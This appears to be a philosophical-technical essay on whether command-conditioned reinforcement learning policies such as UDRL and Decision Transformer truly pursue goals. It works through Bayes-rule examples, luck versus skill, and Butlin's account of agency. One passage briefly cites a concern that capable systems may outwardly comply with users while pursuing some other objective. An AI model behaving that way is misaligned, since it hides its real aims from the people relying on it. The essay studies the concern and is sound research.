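The repair also needs more careful training labels than Schmidhuber's recipe provides. He labels each segment as having earned more than a fraction of its total, which is true only if the total is positive. A segment that lost 2 points, for example, did not earn more than −1, half its total. Segments with positive totals never produce a label below zero, so a network trained only on them has no examples of the command "more than −1" and has to generalize. A designer could avoid both problems by choosing random thresholds below each segment's total.

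In both versions of the example, the revised command signals to the network that the outcome has arrived. Suppose instead that the operator will set the final total to 10 whatever the agent does, but neither the state nor the command reflects this. A frozen policy, whose parameters no longer change, gives the same action probabilities for the same inputs, so the agent will keep working for its 10 points. By the behavioral test, it therefore fails to show an intention to get them.

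That failure is less serious than it looks, because Alice would also keep watering if she didn't know rain was coming, and the original definition depends on the agent's own model of the situation. But Alice could learn about the rain in several ways, such as reading a forecast, hearing it from a neighbor or noticing the clouds. A guarantee can affect the frozen policy only by changing one of its two inputs. Retraining on episodes with the guarantee in place would remove the command's influence, as the equation above shows, but that change would come from the designers' new data, not from anything the policy did with its goal.

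### Acting without deliberating

A network that turns a state and a command into an action does no planning while it acts. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that intentions don't require planning. They discuss model-free agents, which learn by trial and error without building a model of their environment. After training, such an agent in effect looks up its next action. Ashton and Franklin compare this with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, which is fast, effortless thinking, as opposed to the slow analysis of System 2. They warn that many psychologists dispute this division and that it lends no scientific authority to claims about algorithms.

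Ashton and Franklin point out that people do most things without deliberating, and that philosophers such as Davidson still count many of those actions as intentional. So a lack of deliberation doesn't rule out an intention. They take a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They find the want in the agent's reward function, and they replace the belief with the training process, which made an action more probable because it tended to lead to reward. They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since the agent cannot predict what its action will do. They suggest that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment.

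The argument needs a change to fit UDRL, where the command is a better candidate for the agent's desire than the reward function is. Two UDRL agents can share a reward function and even a network, yet one will collect 200 points and the other 20 because their commands differ. The argument's stand-in for belief needs less change, because relabeling pairs each action with the result that followed it. Ashton and Franklin's qualification also applies, and it weakens the functional view because it makes the intention depend on training as well as on the command.

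Abel and Ho take a goal to be more than a state that varies with behavior. They identify two central properties of goals, though they don't offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions. Goals control rational behavior, in that they direct an agent toward actions likely to achieve them and can override habits. Goals are also compositional, in that they combine systematically with other goals and with knowledge about the world. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston Marathon and avoid injury will still train, but will increase her distances slowly. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch.

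Combining two goals is different from combining the behaviors they produce. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and in another situation wants the big piece and a small pink one. Averaging the best routes for these two goals might send the rat straight to the big piece without collecting either small one, whereas a rat with the combined goal would detour to collect all three.

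UDRL can meet this requirement in part. Schmidhuber's commands can include any condition that a program can check against a recorded trajectory, such as earning more than a certain reward while visiting a certain place three to five times. A designer can relabel trajectories with combinations of these conditions and train the network on them directly, which avoids the mistake of averaging. It is unclear whether a network trained on the conditions separately would respond correctly to a combination it had never seen. Combining the goal with new knowledge is harder for a frozen policy. Experimenters test rats for this ability by moving the water in a maze, and they count it as evidence of a goal if a rat soon stops going to the old place. A frozen policy can adjust only if the water's new position appears in its inputs and its training has prepared it to use that information.

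### Goals as predictions

Dennett's position requires much less. An observer who takes his intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. An observer who takes the physical stance instead predicts the system's behavior from the laws that govern its parts. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) summarizes Dennett's test as whether the intentional stance gives better predictions than the physical one. The improvement is easy to see for a command-conditioned policy, because an observer who knows the command can often predict where a robot arm will end up without knowing any of the network's millions of parameters.

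*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of part of this idea. It describes a system only by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. An observer then looks for a teleo-environment, which is an imagined environment together with an event that counts as success. If the system's behavior would maximize the probability that this event happens at least once in that environment, the observer may say that the event is the system's goal and that the system believes it is in that environment.

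Their framework doesn't require the system to be able to observe whether it has succeeded, which bears on the hidden guarantee. Suppose the system's first step leads to one of two environments that it can't tell apart. If it succeeds, it enters X, where only action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters Y, where only action B would bring a first. Even if X is nine times as likely, B is the better choice, because in X the system has already succeeded and its next action doesn't matter. An agent that can't see whether it has succeeded should therefore act as if it hasn't. On this account, a frozen policy that keeps working for points the operator has already guaranteed could be pursuing its goal rationally.

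However, the framework allows far too many goals. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one description of this kind. If a system always responds in the same way to the same history, an observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behavior makes success impossible. The system is then the only one that pursues that goal ideally. Even a stone can be described as having the goal of doing exactly what stones do. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the full mathematics, questions whether behavior can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

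If everything has goals in this sense, it means little to say that a command is one. Defenders of the intentional stance can answer that a description must be useful for prediction as well as consistent with the behavior. McGregor and colleagues agree that their framework lacks this part of Dennett's idea. To predict a stone's behavior from its supposed goal, we would already have to know what the stone was going to do. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a "device" by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimizes. They propose using Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the behavior.

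MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a policy by how much better a hypothesized goal predicts its actions than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right with equal probability and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. They model cheese-seeking mice at every level of competence, each behaving as randomly as its level allows, and keep the model that best predicts the actual mouse's choices. That model also goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

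The same arithmetic gives the functional view a better answer to the objection that it attributes goals too easily. Suppose a policy is commanded to open the left door half the time and the right door half the time, and obeys in 80 percent of cases. The hypothesis that its goal is to open the commanded door scores 0.19, with the command in the role of the cheese's position. The hypothesis that its goal is to open the left door scores 0, because it opens that door only half the time. Adding more doors and commands raises the maximum score. Unlike the stone's supposed goal, the hypothesis that the policy pursues whatever the command specifies is economical, because this one short statement can still cover every case.

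A policy that always opens the wrong door also scores 0.69, because its behavior depends on the command just as strictly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such policies a negative score. They also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it turns. Whether the mouse can "affect" that outcome depends on how the modeler describes it. They add that goals come at different levels of detail. A mouse heading for cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger.

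A command reduces the second problem because it states the outcome explicitly. "Exactly 10" and "more than 9" are different inputs, and an observer can test whether they lead to different actions. But the wording of the command doesn't show what the network has learned to do with it. The first CoinRun agent would have seemed to pursue coins in every level it trained on. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern that more capable systems may behave as their users wish because doing so serves some other objective. This concern is a reason to examine a system's internals as well as its behavior.

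A predictive standard can also favor a different description of the same policy. In the fork example, both paths are certain to fulfill the command, but the behavior function gives "left" a probability of 0.9 because the earlier policy usually went that way. An agent that cared only about fulfilling the command would have no reason to prefer either path, so the best prediction from the goal is an even split, with an average log-probability of −0.69. The network can also be described as a summary of which actions came before which outcomes in its training data. This description predicts that the network will repeat the proportions in that data, which gives a better average log-probability of −0.33.

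## The view that the command is evidence in a prediction

On the view that the command is evidence, the command enters a command-conditioned policy as an assumption that a certain outcome will occur, and the network only predicts which action the earlier policy took on occasions that ended that way. That action may differ from the one that would bring the outcome about. For example, the road people took on days when they reached the airport by noon may not be the road that would get a traveler there by noon today. Most people may take the same road out of habit, and some of them arrive on time only because traffic happens to be light.

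The training method supports this description. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places Decision Transformer closer to behavioral cloning with a desired return added than to any method that learns values. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes such agents as assuming that the desired outcome will happen and then inferring which action they typically took in that case.

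### How Bayes' rule turns a command into an action

Let $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the earlier policy, the one that produced the data, took action $a$ in state $s$. Let $g$ be the event that the commanded outcome followed. The probability that the earlier policy took $a$ and the outcome followed is

$$P(a, g \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s, a).$$

The behavior function is this product divided by the total probability of the outcome over all the actions:

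$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s, a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_0(a' \mid s)\,P(g \mid s, a')}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the earlier policy takes the action times the chance of the outcome after that action. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent trying to bring about $g$ would need only the chance of the outcome after each action, and would take the action with the highest chance. In the formula, that chance only adjusts the probability the earlier policy gave each action.

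### A gamble and a neglected option

Suppose action $a$ always returns 5, while action $b$ returns 10 with probability 0.1 and $-10$ otherwise. Given a command for 10, the policy always picks $b$, because $a$ has never returned 10 and so the policy assigns it a probability of zero. Its average return is $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8$. Given a command for 5, it always picks $a$ and gets 5. Commanding 10 instead of 5 therefore lowers the average return by 13. More data would not help, since every recorded return of 10 followed $b$.

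*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how, in stochastic environments, a command for a high return favors actions whose best results are very good, even if their average results are poor.

Someone who thinks the command is a goal has a good answer to this example. A careful planner whose goal was to get exactly 10 would also pick $b$, because no other action can achieve it. The example then shows only that commanding a large number is a bad way to ask for a high average.

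This answer assumes that all misses are equally bad. Paster and colleagues instead score an agent by the distance between the commanded and achieved outcomes, and suggest the squared difference as a reasonable measure for returns. By that measure, $a$ always misses 10 by 5, for an average penalty of 25. Action $b$ misses by 20 nine times in ten, for an average penalty of 360. The command does not determine which scoring method is correct.

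Winning and losing leave no such room for interpretation. Suppose now that $a$ wins with probability 0.9 and $b$ with probability 0.1, but the earlier policy chose $a$ only a tenth of the time. With a command to win, the formula gives

$$P(a \mid \text{win}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5.$$

The earlier policy rarely took $a$, which exactly offsets $a$'s higher win rate, so the new policy takes each action half the time. It wins with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, compared with 0.18 for the earlier policy and 0.9 for always taking $a$. This is stronger evidence against the functional view than the gamble, because here the policy does badly by the command's own standard. More training on its own results would change the proportions, but a frozen policy would keep taking each action half the time.

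This is one setting from a test of trained policies in *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022). The test varied how often the better action appeared in 1,000 samples and how often it won, so that the two frequencies always offset each other. Return-conditioned policies were equally likely to choose either action in every setting.

The command still makes winning more likely. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exactly imitating the successful part of a policy's record never lowers the success rate, provided the state includes everything the earlier policy relied on. For a single choice, the relative improvement is the square of the ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean, both weighted by how often the earlier policy took each action. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the mean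 is 0.18, which gives 1.78 and matches the 178 percent increase from 0.18 to 0.5.

The improvement almost vanishes when the actions are nearly equally likely to succeed. In Russo's example, an earlier policy chooses equally often between two actions, which succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. After conditioning on success, the policy takes the better action with probability 0.505, and its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. That is 1 percent of the gain from always taking the better action, which would be easy to identify with enough data.

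### Taking luck out of the command

Schmidhuber's original proposal discussed chance and suggested commands for expected reward. The program keeps a running estimate of the average reward for each action in each state. It labels every recorded step with this average instead of the reward the agent received. In the gamble, every use of $b$, including the lucky ones, gets the label −8, and every use of $a$ gets 5. In the win-or-lose example, a command for an expected success rate of 0.9 selects $a$ every time, no matter how rarely the earlier policy took it.

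In longer tasks, chance also affects which state comes next, so the label has to average over everything that might follow. Schmidhuber proposes estimating these averages with dynamic programming, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. He acknowledges that this adopts central aspects of traditional reinforcement learning. The network still maps a command to an action, but the program must now predict rewards to write the labels.

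He also suggests giving the network the current time step as an input. The network could then connect an unusual reward with when it occurred, instead of being "misled by a few lucky past experiences". But it would also have to learn when the exact time matters.

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, learns its labels with neural networks. One network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters. Another predicts each next state from the history and the cluster label, and the training program penalizes the sorting network whenever the label improves the prediction. A cluster of winning gambles would reveal the result in advance, so the penalty discourages it. The training objective also favors labels that help predict the agent's actions, since otherwise a single cluster would be enough. The program then computes the average return in each cluster and trains an ordinary command-conditioned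 policy with these averages as commands. For the gamble, ideal clusters would be "took $a$" and "took $b$", with the same labels of 5 and −8.

Paster and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a policy reliably achieves a commanded outcome if and only if knowing the outcome would not change the probabilities of the environment's transitions. A return of 10 from the gamble fails this condition, because knowing it reveals that the gamble paid off. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem, and the corrected version requires a policy that conditions on the whole history.

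Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks with chance in them:

- In the gambling task, one action always pays 1, and two others gamble at a loss on average.
- In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20 percent chance of not placing a piece in the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games come from a near-optimal player and half from one who only ever stacks pieces on the right and hopes. The wins in the data therefore mix skill with luck.
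- In a simplified version of the puzzle 2048, new tiles appear at random and the agent earns 1 for making a tile of 128. The data come from a trained expert and a random player.

They compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, a value-based method that learns from a fixed dataset. The highest possible average return in each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
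|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for Decision Transformer is doubtful. Paster and colleagues' text gives at most 0.2 for return conditioning on this task, and a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER scored 0.99 with either kind of network. In 2048, the return-conditioned agent did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5 percent of them, as one would expect if the problem is which quantity the network estimates rather than how accurately it does so.

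Yang and colleagues object that two very different behaviors can have the same average return, so a policy given that average as its command mixes them. Their method, dichotomy of control, is named for the Stoic distinction between what a person can and cannot change. It replaces the return with a learned code for the future of a trajectory. The code may carry information about the agent's future actions, but none about rewards or next states beyond what can be predicted from the history and the current action. To act, the program samples many codes, predicts the average return for each, and gives the policy the code with the highest predicted return.

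In the two-action test, dichotomy of control came close to the best possible result in every setting. Yang and colleagues also tested it on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crossing ice may slip sideways, after replacing some of the recorded actions with random ones. With 30 percent random actions, dichotomy of control and Decision Transformer did about equally well. With 50 percent, dichotomy of control did better at every level of slipperiness. With 70 percent, it still learned reasonable policies, while Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation.

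Russo describes a simpler repair that needs no clusters or codes. The designer rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each trajectory a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gamble, 5 becomes 0.75, 10 becomes 1 and −10 becomes 0. Action $a$ then counts as a success three times in four and $b$ one time in ten. If the earlier policy took both equally often, the new policy, when commanded to succeed, selects $a$ with probability $0.75 / 0.85$, or about 0.88. The average return rises from −1.5 to about 3.5.

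Conditioning on a return above some threshold gives no such guarantee. Russo finds that a moderately high threshold can work better than his random labels because it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply. But a threshold set too high selects actions whose returns are poor on average and vary widely.

These repairs make the command refer to what a way of acting tends to produce, rather than to what happened on one occasion. The policy can then fulfill its commands by its own actions. Someone who holds the evidence view can accept that the repaired systems do well and add that the labeling program supplied the knowledge of what works.

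### When an action looks like a clue

The calculations so far assumed that the records show how often each action really leads to the outcome. That assumption fails if whoever produced the records knew something that the policy does not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. In the records, opening box 1 always yields the prize, and so does opening box 2.

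A model trained on these records without the expert's information has no reason to prefer either box, so it picks one at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. When the expert opens a box, her choice is evidence about where the prize is. The model's choice is not evidence, because the location of the prize had no influence on it. The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention, an action set from outside the system of causes being modeled. In the standard notation,

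$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Ortega and colleagues argue that commands cause the same error. Whoever issues a command chooses the outcome it specifies, so conditioning on that outcome as if it were an observation gives the model false information about hidden circumstances.

A hypothetical example shows how much damage this can do. A mountain road is open one day in five. A driver who listens to the road report takes the mountain road whenever it is open and always arrives within an hour. On other days she takes the valley road, which gets anyone there within an hour half the time. She therefore arrives within an hour on $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ of all days, and she took the mountain road on a third of the days when she arrived within an hour.

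A policy trained on her trips without the road report, and commanded to arrive within an hour, takes the mountain road a third of the time, whether or not the road is open. If a closed road always means arriving late, the policy succeeds with probability $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.2 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5 = 0.4$. A policy that ignored the command and copied the driver's overall habits would succeed with probability 0.44, and one that always took the valley road would succeed with probability 0.5. The command therefore lowers the policy's chance of arriving within an hour. This doesn't contradict Russo's theorem, because the state lacks the report that the driver relied on.

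Decision Transformer also reads its own past actions, which creates a further risk. Ortega and colleagues simulated a model of an expert choosing among five slot machines. The expert picks the best machine 60 percent of the time, and that machine pays out three times as often as the others. When the model treated its own earlier choices as evidence of what the expert knew, two of three runs settled on a wrong machine. When it treated them as interventions, it explored more, and by the end of all three runs it mostly chose the best machine. These six runs of 20 rounds only illustrate the effect, but the derivation behind it is general.

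The error is harmless if no hidden factor affects both the action and the result, or if the observations reveal that factor. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act while an expert reports what she would have done at each point, and training the model on her reports. This requires an expert during training. They describe learning to adapt in this way from a fixed set of recordings as an open problem that no amount of data can solve without assumptions about the hidden factors.

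Work presented by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, identifies a related problem called predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model's implicit prediction of the policy behind its actions misleads it. The Bayes formula can cause a similar problem. Suppose an opening move $a$ wins for certain with the right second move, but the earlier policy found that second move only one time in ten. Another opening, $b$, wins half the time. If the earlier policy used both equally often, a policy commanded to win chooses $a$ with probability $0.1 / 0.6$, or one in six. After $a$, the same command would produce the right second move every time, because no other move won from there. The policy could therefore win every game by opening with $a$, but it usually opens with $b$ because the formula weights $a$ by how often the earlier policy won after it.

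### Where the two questions have the same answer

In a deterministic environment, a sequence of actions that once led from a state to an outcome will do so again, so records of past successes show what would succeed. If the records contain a success from the current state, every action with a positive probability under the formula begins a route that works. As long as the program keeps the command up to date, an exact behavior function then fulfills it every time, even if it reproduces the records' bias toward some routes over others.

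Paster and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for learning from fixed data are deterministic or nearly so, which helps explain why the problem with chance was easy to miss. In a deterministic environment, ESPER's best clustering puts every trajectory in its own cluster, so the method becomes ordinary return conditioning. ESPER and return conditioning mostly performed similarly on nine datasets of simulated walking and running.

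The agreement depends on the data containing the actions that work. Even then, success in deterministic tasks cannot show that a policy selects actions for what they would bring about, just as correct numbers up to 1,000 did not show which rule Wittgenstein's pupil was following. Tests in environments with chance or hidden causes can distinguish such a policy from one that only predicts which actions go with the commanded outcome. Paster and colleagues note that many real tasks, including driving and conversation, are of this kind.

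### Planning as inference

A more ambitious defense is that the policy does infer actions from outcomes, but this doesn't count against its having a goal. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012) describe planning as inference, in which an agent assumes that it will receive reward and works out which policy makes this assumption most plausible. Solway and Botvinick (2012), in *Goal-directed decision making as probabilistic inference*, use a model of this kind for the brain's goal-oriented system. This system selects actions by their anticipated outcomes, whereas the habit system stores associations between stimuli and responses. *Goal-Directed Decision Making with Spiking Neurons* compares two accounts of biological data, planning as inference and a simulated network of neurons. If people pursue goals by reasoning backward from an assumed success, a policy that does the same could be pursuing one too.

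The behavior function differs from Botvinick and Toussaint's agent, which looks for the policy that makes reward most probable. In the win-or-lose example that policy is "always take $a$", which wins with probability 0.9. The agent ignores how often $a$ was taken before, whereas the behavior function keeps that earlier preference and gives $a$ a probability of one half. Both calculations reason from an outcome to an action, but only Botvinick and Toussaint's finds the action most likely to produce the outcome.

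The missing step is small. Dividing the action's probability under the command by its probability in the earlier policy removes the habit:

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

The ratio is $0.5 / 0.1 = 5$ for $a$ and $0.5 / 0.9 \approx 0.56$ for $b$, so an agent that chose the action with the highest ratio would always take $a$. A network trained on empty commands as well as real ones would already contain both probabilities in the ratio, because an empty command makes it imitate the earlier policy. The network can therefore contain the information needed to choose well, even though the standard procedure of sampling from $P(a \mid s, g)$ doesn't use it.

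Planning as inference also goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that exact inference treats the agent as if it had some control over the environment as well as over its actions. In the gamble, once we assume a return of 10, we must also infer that $b$ will pay off, though it does so only one time in ten. Plans based on this inference take reckless risks. The remedy is to fix the environment's probabilities at their true values and let the inference change only the agent's actions. Russo notes that the corrected method amounts to a new optimization problem, which its users solve by dynamic programming or repeated improvement of the policy, whereas conditioning on success takes a single application of Bayes' rule.

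*The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* raises a further objection to simple conditioning. An agent could choose a target at random, with more desirable outcomes more likely, and then infer an action from it, but its choice of target would ignore whether it can bring that outcome about. An agent that gave a return of 10 a weight of 0.9 and a return of 5 a weight of 0.1 would gamble nine times in ten and average −6.7. A person with the same preferences would normally consider the odds before aiming for 10.

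### Mistaking luck for skill

People also confuse luck with skill, and we don't deny that they have goals. A woman who once won at roulette by betting on 17 may bet on it every week. She intends to win but has a false belief about how to do it. If she can have a goal despite that mistake, it seems unfair to deny that a policy has one because it picks the losing gamble.

The comparison holds for some policies, such as one trained on a few runs in which $b$ happened to win. Like the woman at the roulette table, that policy has misleading records, and more records would correct it. But the behavior function in the win-or-lose example is not mistaken about its records, because half of the recorded wins did follow $a$ and half followed $b$. Seeing how often 17 loses would give the woman a reason to change her bet, whereas the policy's training data already include the losses, labeled "lose", and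 it still chooses each action half the time when given the command "win".

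## The view that the training history decides

Two systems can respond in the same way to every input but have come to do so for different reasons. For example, a mechanical pump may move blood as well as a heart does. On a common theory in the philosophy of biology, pumping is the heart's function because earlier hearts that pumped helped animals survive and reproduce. That history is also why a heart that stops has failed at something, while a glacier that stops has not. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that goals depend on history in a similar way and that only certain kinds of learning produce them. If he is right, nobody can tell whether a command is a policy's goal by examining the finished network without also knowing how training connected the command to the actions.

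### From learned responses to instrumental ones

Butlin begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behavior governed by thought. As Butlin sets out the theory, an output is an action under three conditions:

1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. The correlation is part of the reason why it learns this.

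Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets while exploring and finds them tasty. The visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view then comes to trigger pecking because it correlates with red pellets. Dretske would say that the bird now pecks because it thinks there are red pellets in front of it. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating, but its manufacturer made that connection. Evolution made a similar connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. On Dretske's theory, neither the thermostat nor the plant acts, because neither learned its response. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter when evolution and design do not. Butlin grants the learning requirement without fully defending it, though he suggests that an agent needs some independence from what its designers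 knew.

His own complaint is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 network, was trained by supervised learning to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. An internal pattern that correlates with pandas comes to cause the answer "panda", and training preserves this connection because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its function is to sort photographs, much as the heart's function is to pump blood.

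AlexNet cannot learn from the effects of its answers, because calling one photograph a panda doesn't change which photograph comes next. In a video game, a player's moves partly determine what it will face later. It may have to give up a few points now to reach a room where it can earn many more. Q-learning passes credit backward from the points earned in the room to the move that led to its door. Eventually the system makes that move because of what the move leads to. Butlin calls this instrumental behavior, and he defines an agent by two conditions:

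- It responds selectively to its inputs, and learning is part of what made it do so.
- The process behind this is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the process functions to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

On Butlin's view, a system is an agent only if its learning is sensitive to consequences. This excludes a robot programmed to run through one known maze, which behaves instrumentally but has not learned to, and AlexNet, which has learned but not from consequences.

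That sensitivity can be indirect. In Monte Carlo control, a simple form of reinforcement learning, the system follows one policy many times and averages the total reward that followed each action in each state. It then shifts toward the actions with higher averages. It keeps no record of which state an action led to, but that resulting state affects the total reward, and Butlin counts this as enough. UDRL also learns from the total reward after an action without modeling how that reward arose.

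### A perfect mimic

Suppose engineers train a network to play a game by Q-learning, record the move it makes in every situation, and train a second network to reproduce those moves by supervised learning. The two networks play identically. Butlin holds that the Q-learning network is an agent and its mimic is not. The consequences of moves shaped the Q-learning network directly but affected the mimic only through the records. The mimic's training would have run the same way on a list of arbitrary moves.

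On Butlin's account, a Q-learning network that can no longer learn is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. Ending a command-conditioned policy's training therefore does not count against its agency. Butlin's account separates agents from hearts and classifiers, but he says it does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so a policy could meet both conditions and still lack anything like a human intention.

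Butlin changed some of his verdicts in a 2024 paper, according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of Sorbonne Université course slides about that paper. In 2022 he denied that language models trained only to predict text are agents. In the 2024 paper he treats chatbots built on such models as borderline, since they may learn systematically from the text of a conversation, and he counts chatbots further trained by reinforcement learning as agents. His criterion is still sensitivity to instrumental value, but he now distinguishes having a goal from having a desire. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man whose mental state makes him turn on radios although he sees nothing good in doing so. The state directs his behavior but hardly seems to be a desire.

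One of Butlin's further conditions for desire is that the way a system selects actions must be subject to a standard of serving its objectives. He thinks that whether a language model meets this condition depends on whether training gave it the function of producing outputs that serve the goals specified in its inputs. The same question arises for a command-conditioned policy, since every example in its training includes an input that specifies a goal.

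### Three training histories

Butlin does not discuss command-conditioned policies, so what follows extends his conditions to them. These policies fall between AlexNet and Q-learning. The network is trained by supervised learning, but its labels record what happened after an action, and in UDRL and GCSL the network's own behavior produces most of the data. All of these policies learn to respond selectively, so whether they meet his conditions depends on whether their training is sensitive to instrumental value.

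A policy that imitates another system's logs without any command is Butlin's mimic. In the two-action example, $a$ wins with probability 0.9 and $b$ with probability 0.1, and the earlier policy chose $a$ 10% of the time. If the two win rates are swapped but the recorded choices stay the same, the imitating policy still takes $a$ 10% of the time. But for a policy trained on the same choices with hindsight commands, the probability of taking $a$ under the command "win" falls from 0.5 to about 0.01.

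Decision Transformer learns from fixed records of other policies, but it is more than a mimic because information about consequences influences its training, as Butlin requires. Still, nothing in that training promotes winning. The program adjusts the network to reproduce the recorded actions, and would do so just as thoroughly for actions that went with losing.

Hindsight experience replay trains a value function, so it clearly meets both conditions in the ordinary way. Relabeling by itself therefore does not disqualify a system.

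Iterated UDRL and GCSL are the hard cases, because each round of training changes the behavior that the next round learns from. The earlier game with two opening moves shows the effect. Opening $b$ wins half the time, and opening $a$ wins only with the right second move. After one round of training, a policy commanded to win opens with $a$ one time in six and then always makes that second move. Suppose it plays another round with the same command and trains only on those games. It wins every game it opens with $a$ but only half of those it opens with $b$, so the odds of opening with $a$ (its probability divided by that of $b$) double from 1/5 to 2/5. Each further round doubles the odds again, so the probability of $a$ rises from 0.17 to 0.29 to 0.44 and approaches 1.

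Once the policy has learned to exploit the position that $a$ leads to, it comes to open with $a$ because of that position. Credit passes backward in the same way in Q-learning, but here no part of the system estimates a value.

Butlin describes reinforcement learners as equipped with the algorithms that improve them, and it seems fair to treat UDRL the same way. The system would then include both the network and the program that issues commands, collects trajectories and relabels them. Someone could object that the network itself learns only to reproduce actions and that the program does the selecting, but on this view the program is part of the system.

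### Whether relabeling selects for success

Butlin's second condition also requires that the process function to promote a kind of feedback, such as reward. Whether relabeling does this depends on which commands the designers issue. The effect is easy to calculate in the two-action example, but that example has only one step. Butlin would not normally count a system that solves such a problem as an agent, because its choices don't affect its later inputs.

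Suppose each round trains the policy only on the latest round's trials. Let $\bar p_n$ be the share of $a$ among all the trials in round $n$, whatever their commands, and let $p_{n+1}$ be the probability of $a$ under the command "win" after training on them. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{\bar p_n}{1-\bar p_n}.$$

Training multiplies the odds of $a$ by 9 under "win" and divides them by 9 under "lose". The table gives the probability of $a$ after each round for two ways of issuing commands.

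| Round | Only "win" issued: $a$ under "win" | Only "win" issued: $a$ under "lose" | Both issued equally: $a$ under "win" | Both issued equally: $a$ under "lose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If the designers command only "win", the policy soon takes $a$ almost every time and wins nine times in ten, the best possible rate. A type of organism that leaves nine times as many offspring as its rival spreads through a population by the same arithmetic. This process is close enough to selection for success to meet Butlin's requirement.

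But the policy also takes $a$ when someone commands it to lose. By the fourth round it does so 90 percent of the time, because almost all of its recorded losses now come from unlucky uses of $a$. The training history supports saying that this system has the goal of winning, but not that its goal is whatever the command specifies.

If the designers issue both commands equally often, the command still influences the policy's actions, but training doesn't fully select the better action. The policy settles at taking $a$ with probability 0.9 under "win", so it wins with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ instead of the 0.9 it would get by always taking $a$. Further rounds don't help. A single round of training would also reduce a perfect policy, which always takes $a$ to win and $b$ to lose, to the same 0.82.

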